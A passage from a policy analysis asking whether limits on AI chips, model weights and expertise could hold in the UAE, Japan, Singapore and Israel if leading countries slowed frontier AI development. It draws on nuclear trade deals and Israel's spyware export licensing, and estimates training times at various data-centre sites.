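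The supplier can also relax its conditions. The United States agreed to nuclear trade with India in 2008, although India had tested nuclear weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters promised reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since.

### Israel's licences for spyware

Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone, sometimes without the owner tapping anything. Its operator can then read messages and switch on the microphone. Israel treats such software as a defence export, so under the Defense Export Control Law of 2007 a company needs the defence ministry's permission to market it abroad and again to deliver it. The ministry considers who will use the product and for what.

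The law did not prevent serious abuse. In July 2021, Amnesty International and a group of news organisations reported traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries. In December 2021, Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's software to hack the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees. An English court found that people acting for Dubai's ruler had used Pegasus against his former wife and her lawyers. NSO says it sells only to vetted governments, for fighting crime and terrorism.

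The UAE was keeping its nuclear promise at the time of the Dubai case. The country's character can't explain both outcomes, so the way outsiders controlled each technology probably mattered more.

Israel's licences covered the sale, but the abuse came afterwards. The ministry could approve a foreign police force as a buyer, but the police force then chose whose phones to hack, and no inspector visited to check. Most victims did not know anyone was spying on them, and much of the evidence came from Amnesty and from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which examined phones one at a time.

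Israel's government also had reasons to approve sales to dubious customers. The New York Times reported in January 2022 that Israel had used sales of Pegasus to win diplomatic support, including from Arab states with which it wanted better relations. The ministry was therefore supposed to restrain an industry that was useful to the government's foreign policy.

### What the American blacklist changed

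On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware companies, NSO and Candiru, on its trade blacklist, along with one company each from Russia and Singapore. American firms now needed a licence to sell these companies controlled goods, software or technology. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that licence applications face a "presumption of denial". The blacklist made American equipment harder for NSO to buy and alarmed its lenders and customers, but it did not stop NSO from selling its Pegasus spyware.

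Later that month the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries whose governments could buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Mexico were among those removed. Israel made the cut under the same 2007 law that had allowed the earlier sales, but applying the law loosely now had more serious consequences. The blacklist was probably a major reason for the cut, though the July revelations had also angered friendly governments, above all France, whose president was reportedly a possible target.

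Stricter licensing in Israel couldn't control people who worked elsewhere. A former Israeli intelligence officer had already built Intellexa, which sold a rival program called Predator through companies in Cyprus, Greece and other countries. DarkMatter, a company in Abu Dhabi, had hired former American and Israeli intelligence staff. Both cases began before the 2021 cut, so it didn't cause them, but they show that people with these skills could work abroad. Barcelona is a better example of a later shift. Several Israeli specialists in finding software flaws have set up there in recent years, although the sunshine and lower costs also attract them.

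By 2024 the spyware market was widely spread. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps connections between 435 entities in 42 countries. Many are investors, suppliers and holding companies, so far fewer make spyware, but a buyer that Israel refuses can try sellers in other countries.

Outside pressure has also become less consistent, with the US government both regulating the spyware industry and buying from it. American investors bought NSO in 2025, but in January 2026 the company was still under Israeli export control and still trying to get off the blacklist. In October 2025, a US court barred it from targeting WhatsApp. In the same year, however, American immigration authorities revived a contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, and the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

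### When do limits hold?

The two technologies suggest four conditions for a bargain that holds:

1. There are few suppliers, so a buyer that rejects the terms can't easily go elsewhere.
2. Inspectors can see and count the important goods.
3. The supplier can withdraw a benefit that the buyer still needs.
4. The state that enforces the limits doesn't profit when someone breaks them.

Two technologies are a tiny sample, and it is easy to find conditions that fit known cases. Still, the spyware record suggests that meeting one condition isn't enough. NSO could withdraw the benefit by disconnecting a customer from Pegasus, and said it had done so several times after abuses. But it often learned about abuse from outsiders, and it lost a paying customer whenever it acted.

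| Technology | Few suppliers | Open to inspection | Benefit can be withdrawn | Enforcing state gains from breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Yes | Yes | Mostly, through fuel and parts | Rarely |
| Spyware | No | No | Yes, by the seller | Often |
| AI chips | Yes, for now | Location yes, use only partly | Future chips only | Sometimes |
| Model weights | Few at the frontier, many just behind it | Hardly | Not after copying | Sometimes |
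| Know-how | Perhaps a few hundred people | No | No | Often |

AI chips are the closest parallel to reactors, because they have one dominant supplier and sit in large buildings that need a lot of power. But servers are much easier to move than reactors, as Singapore's fraud case shows, and counting them doesn't show what model they run.

G42's planned monitoring resembles the Saudi inspections more than the Emirati ones, because it would cover only the chips that G42 declares. It would not cover a data centre full of Huawei chips elsewhere in the UAE. An AI version of the Additional Protocol would let inspectors ask about any large data centre in the country, wherever its chips came from. It would also need inspectors who don't work for the supplier, since the US government wants to protect its chip technology and may care less about safety tests.

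A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, but a chip keeps working for years without anyone's permission. Blacklisting Megaspeed cuts it off from American semiconductors (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026), but doesn't switch off the servers it already has.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for chips in the UAE. A secret enrichment plant would put a quarter of the country's electricity at risk and earn it nothing. But G42, which the state controls, collects the same data-centre rent from a developer that skips its safety tests as from a careful one. To meet the condition, the government would have to lose something valuable, such as its next chip shipment, whenever it tolerated a breach.

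**Model weights** fit the conditions badly, because nobody can recall a copy and models with public weights are only months behind the best closed ones. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and rents out access, though, it can cut off a customer at once, as Anthropic had to do to foreign users in June 2026. A second mover can therefore make a credible bargain about how it uses a model if it rents access, but mostly can't if it receives a copy.

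**Know-how** is the hardest of the three to control, and spyware shows what may happen to it. A government can refuse to license a product, but engineers can build something similar in Cyprus or Abu Dhabi. It can also restrict the engineers, as China reportedly did with two of Manus's founders, but democracies would rightly hesitate to do this to people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers need chips to use what they know, so controlling chips limits the damage somewhat.

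All of this assumes that the supplier wants to keep its own conditions, and two US decisions in July 2026 give reason to doubt that. On 10 July the US government dropped the licence requirement for G42's chips, and less than two weeks later it signed the nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. In both cases it valued an ally's investment and goodwill more than terms it had once insisted on. A follower state that expects the terms to soften has good reason to wait for a better offer, and one that accepted strict terms early, as the UAE did in 2009, may feel that it conceded too much.

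## If the leading countries slowed AI development, could it continue in these countries?

A slowdown of a few months would probably not move frontier development to Israel, Singapore, Japan or the UAE. A slowdown of several years might, and the UAE would be the most likely destination. Much would depend on whether the US government applied its rules to American companies abroad.

No leading country has agreed to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea in September 2026, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes major safety laws or global cooperation as unlikely before a serious incident. Some AI companies have taken small steps. Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

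### What the proposals say about other countries

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. According to the statement, competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. But the statement doesn't name any other country whose help would be needed, and building the tools is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

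In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in September by proposing a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, developers in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The UAE, the second mover with the biggest data centres, is an American ally but not a democracy, so it would join only at the third and hardest step.

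At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers. They would have to:

- assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally
- submit it to outside testing, after which the government could block its release or even its training
- admit outside evaluators to their offices and systems
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones
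- hold back models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have caught up

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan for other countries is mostly about China and combines safety talks with chip export controls. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei also intends the principles to be used in laws outside the United States. Japan's parliament could therefore adopt them, but the plan doesn't depend on Japan doing so.

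The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September, is weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Companies are to "press ahead" and police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Even if binding, they would improve oversight but not slow AI development. No company from the four second movers has signed.

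### Is anyone warning about relocation?

People who object to a slowdown usually argue that China would overtake the United States, not that laboratories would move to Tokyo or Abu Dhabi. Trump gave this reason one weekend in September. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI to developing economies that same weekend. Hsiao adds that Amodei concedes a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

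Britain has had some debate about AI developers relocating. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections, some optimists hoped that tougher American rules would give Britain an advantage. Dacombe (2026), in *America's AI backlash won't help Britain*, thinks this very unlikely, because all 50 states would have to become less competitive than Britain. This is a good argument if individual states make the rules, since a developer that dislikes California's rules can go to Texas. A federal law would cover all 50 states at once, but Abu Dhabi can offer developers far more power and new data centres than Britain can.

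A company's reason to move also depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of these measures:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
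| Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if it keeps it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. But if they are even roughly right, hardly any company would move abroad to avoid the proposed law, since building a large data centre takes about two years. Companies could realistically avoid a short slowdown only by using existing sites abroad.

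Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. Lifland believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, and therefore wants an international agreement. The longer the slowdown, the more time a company or government has to build an alternative elsewhere.

### Could a site in Abu Dhabi train a frontier model?

The US government let G42 buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips in November 2025. Nvidia rates the B200, a common Blackwell chip, at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. Advertised figures twice as high assume half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of the rated speed.

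- Speed of the whole site: 35,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.15 × 10^19 operations a second
- Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (3.15 × 10^19) = about 3.2 million seconds, or 37 days

At 30% of the rated speed, the run would take 49 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, it could take as few as 18. The same method gives rough times for other sites:

| Site | Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
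|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus | About 80,000 | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| G42's allowance of November 2025 | 35,000 | 3.7 days | 37 days |
| Datasection's site near Osaka | About 15,000 | 9 days | 86 days |
| Israel's civilian supercomputer, if its processors were as fast as B200s | About 4,000 | 32 days | 322 days |

Most frontier models may need even less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. These claims suit Anthropic's preference for capability thresholds over compute limits, but the company also knows better than anyone else how much compute its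 training runs used.

If Kaplan is right, G42's 2025 allowance would have been enough to train most of this year's Claude models, each in about five weeks or less. Most of them would also have fallen below a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Even so, the UAE would have needed more than the hardware to produce one of these models.

### Why one training run is not a frontier programme

Before a final training run, researchers test different data, model designs and training methods in many smaller experiments. Some large runs fail. After the final run, they train the model further on particular skills and test it. Serving customers then requires more chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models.

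Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses nine times as much compute on this other work as on the final run. With 35,000 chips, the whole project would take about a year, compared with 37 days for the final run alone. Rivals with ten times as many chips could do the whole project in about five weeks.

Methods also matter at least as much as chips. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A newcomer that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP using published methods would very likely get a worse one than Anthropic could with the same compute.

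But a stolen or transferred frontier model could supply some of the missing expertise, because such models now do a growing share of AI research. A team in Abu Dhabi with the weights of a strong model could use thousands of copies to write code and run experiments. Weights could therefore make up for a shortage of skilled staff more than they could a few years ago, but the team would still need chips to run the copies.

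### What a developer would need, and who could deny it

| Need | Who could deny it | How well this would work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government; Nvidia; Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them | Well for new chips, badly for installed ones |
| Power | The host government | Very well |
| Staff | Their home governments; the host, through visas | Partly |
| Model weights | The developer; the US government, through export controls | Well until somebody makes a copy abroad |
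| Research methods | Employers, through secrecy and contracts | Badly |
| Customers | Governments of large markets | Well, unless the developer needs no outside customers |

The host government has the most immediate control. A site with 35,000 chips uses too much power to hide, and a government like the UAE's could disconnect it within hours without a frontier AI law.

A developer that defied American law could lose its American users and investors. That risk would deter an ordinary business, but not a government that wanted a model for its armed forces or a company that had a rich sponsor and used the model only for research.

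### American laboratories at foreign sites

An American developer could use a foreign data centre without moving any staff, since an engineer in San Francisco can start a training run in Abu Dhabi over the internet. Several leading developers, though not Anthropic, can already import chips into the UAE without individual licences.

The proposed waiting period would be particularly easy to avoid if the law covered only work inside the United States. Without training anything abroad, the developer could copy a new model to Abu Dhabi, have it do research there for 60 days, and bring the results home. G42's planned monitoring might not reveal what the model was working on. The law would therefore have to apply to the developer wherever its computers are.

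Voluntary slowdowns create a different risk, which is that an impatient researcher may resign and look for a sponsor with chips. The company itself has no reason to move to another country, because it chose to slow down. Gulf sovereign wealth funds are obvious candidates to sponsor such a researcher.

### A local developer that catches up

If the leaders slowed down, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute or a Japanese company such as SB Intuitions could gain on them. A local developer could start from a model with public weights, since the best of these are only months behind the leading models. It could also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

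Both shortcuts mostly help a developer follow the leaders. If the leaders held back their newest models, a developer in Abu Dhabi would have nothing better to copy than the models already released, and would have to do original research to get ahead. The legal delays that Lifland modelled look too short for that, but a government that kept hiring researchers and buying chips for five years might well manage it.

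A slowdown that covered only the United States would also leave Chinese models available to build on. Xi made his offer of an open-source network at the BRICS summit in New Delhi. The UAE is the only one of the four second movers that belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, which it joined in 2024. An Emirati developer that relied on Chinese models would risk its supply of American chips.

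### Chinese laboratories in foreign data centres

The November limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies is equal to about 330 B200 chips, which is strict enough for its purpose if the US government can enforce it. At the speeds assumed above, 330 chips would take almost 11 years to perform 10^26 operations and over a year to perform 10^25.

Enforcing this limit in Japan and Singapore would make an American slowdown easier to defend. The United States can safely slow down only while its lead lasts, and the rented chips help Chinese developers shorten that lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei, replying to worries about China, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls. One, the Chip Security Act, is meant to make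 exported chips report their location, including those in the four second movers.

### How far would American law reach?

American courts presume that a law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Congress has done so with sanctions on Iran, which cover foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control. A slowdown law with a similar clause would cover OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi. A laboratory could try to become a foreign company, but the US government can block the sale of an American business to foreign owners on security grounds.

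The government can also control models directly. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. These actions limited who could use the models and didn't restrict how companies trained them, but they showed that officials could act quickly against a particular model without a new law.

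The United States has less control over people. In October 2022 the US government required American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips, and some left their jobs at Chinese companies. A similar rule for frontier AI could stop many Americans from working at a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, but it would not apply to an Indian or French researcher who had left the United States. It would also be much harder to justify against an ally such as Japan than against China.

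The United States has the most power over an American laboratory at a foreign site and the least over a local developer with its own staff and installed chips. In intermediate cases, Washington could threaten to withhold the next shipment of chips. This would work slowly but fairly reliably as the developer's existing chips became obsolete.

### How the four countries could make a slowdown hold

The simplest contribution would be a promise not to host any training run that another participating government had blocked. Singapore has already shown similar deference to another government, when it accepted China's decision to block the sale of Manus. Suppose an American agency stopped a developer from training a model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks:

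1. The agency would tell the governments of the other participating countries, without revealing how the model works.
2. Data-centre operators there would have to report any customer planning a run above an agreed size, including its parent company.
3. Inspectors would compare the reports with electricity use and chip records. They could also visit large sites that had reported nothing.
4. The host would refuse permission for the run until testers from both countries agreed that the safeguards were good enough.

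Data centre operators could check limits on compute much more easily than limits on capability. They can count the chips a customer uses, but only somebody with access to the model can tell whether it has become dangerous. Amodei considered both kinds of limit and now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies use for research. For countries with large data centres and few people who can test models, Lifland's choice is more practical, at least at first.

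Japan's and Singapore's safety institutes could share the testing, and every participating country could accept the results, as Anthropic has asked Japan to do. The institutes would need access to unreleased models, which neither appears to have. Japan would also need to extend its planned bill to cover training runs, including those for customers abroad.

### Why they might refuse

The four governments could reasonably object that Washington has not accepted such rules itself. Abiri also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. A government that took this advice would be right to wonder how long a new American policy would last.

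If everyone stopped at current levels, American companies would also keep the best models, and Israel and the UAE would still have to buy access to them. The June 2026 order against foreign users showed how quickly that access can end. Both countries have recently been at war and may want the strongest AI they can get for defence.

The UAE has the most money at stake, since an empty data centre earns nothing. Singapore has little land or power for large training runs, so it would lose almost nothing by promising not to host them. Japan is in between. It has a large market and plans for a national model, but its government already wants binding safety duties.

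A better offer might change some of these answers. The United States could guarantee the four countries access to American models, give them seats on the body that decides when to relax the limits, and promise that no neighbour would get better terms. The guarantee would help the bargain last by giving them something to lose if they cheated. But it would have to survive a change of president, which few executive promises do.

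### Coalitions without the superpowers

Some researchers think smaller countries shouldn't wait for Washington and Beijing to act. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour et al.) argues that these countries can neither win the AI race nor stop it alone. A middle power can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower builds AI safely and respects its independence afterwards. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager", a harsh term that describes the UAE's position fairly accurately.

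Its alternative is a treaty among middle powers against developing superintelligence. Members would monitor AI development on their own territory, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and limit imports of those countries' AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions and eventually to economic isolation. The coalition would try to grow until even the superpowers found it costly to stay out.

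Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies essential materials and equipment, and South Korea makes much of the memory. But all of them depend on the United States for trade or defence, and an embargo would hurt them too. A coalition with Japan but without the Netherlands or South Korea would be much weaker, and each country has a reason to let another go first. The plan usefully describes what pressure would require, but it is hard to imagine these governments isolating their main ally over a danger that Washington disputes.

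*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the two superpowers pool money, researchers and computing power to build advanced AI together, so that they depend less on American and Chinese companies. Japan's chip industry and Singapore's researchers would be valuable to the project. But if the leading countries slowed down, the project could catch up with them, backed by several governments. To prevent this, its members would have to accept the same limits as the leading countries from the beginning, before they had spent billions on a model they wanted to finish.

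A strict worldwide agreement would need these countries' help even with small data centres. Lifland cites as one possible model a 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At the speeds assumed above, 330 B200s could do that much computation in 39 days, and Israel's civilian supercomputer might need only about three days. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor ordinary commercial data centres as well as the giant campus in Abu Dhabi, and only the host government could let them in.
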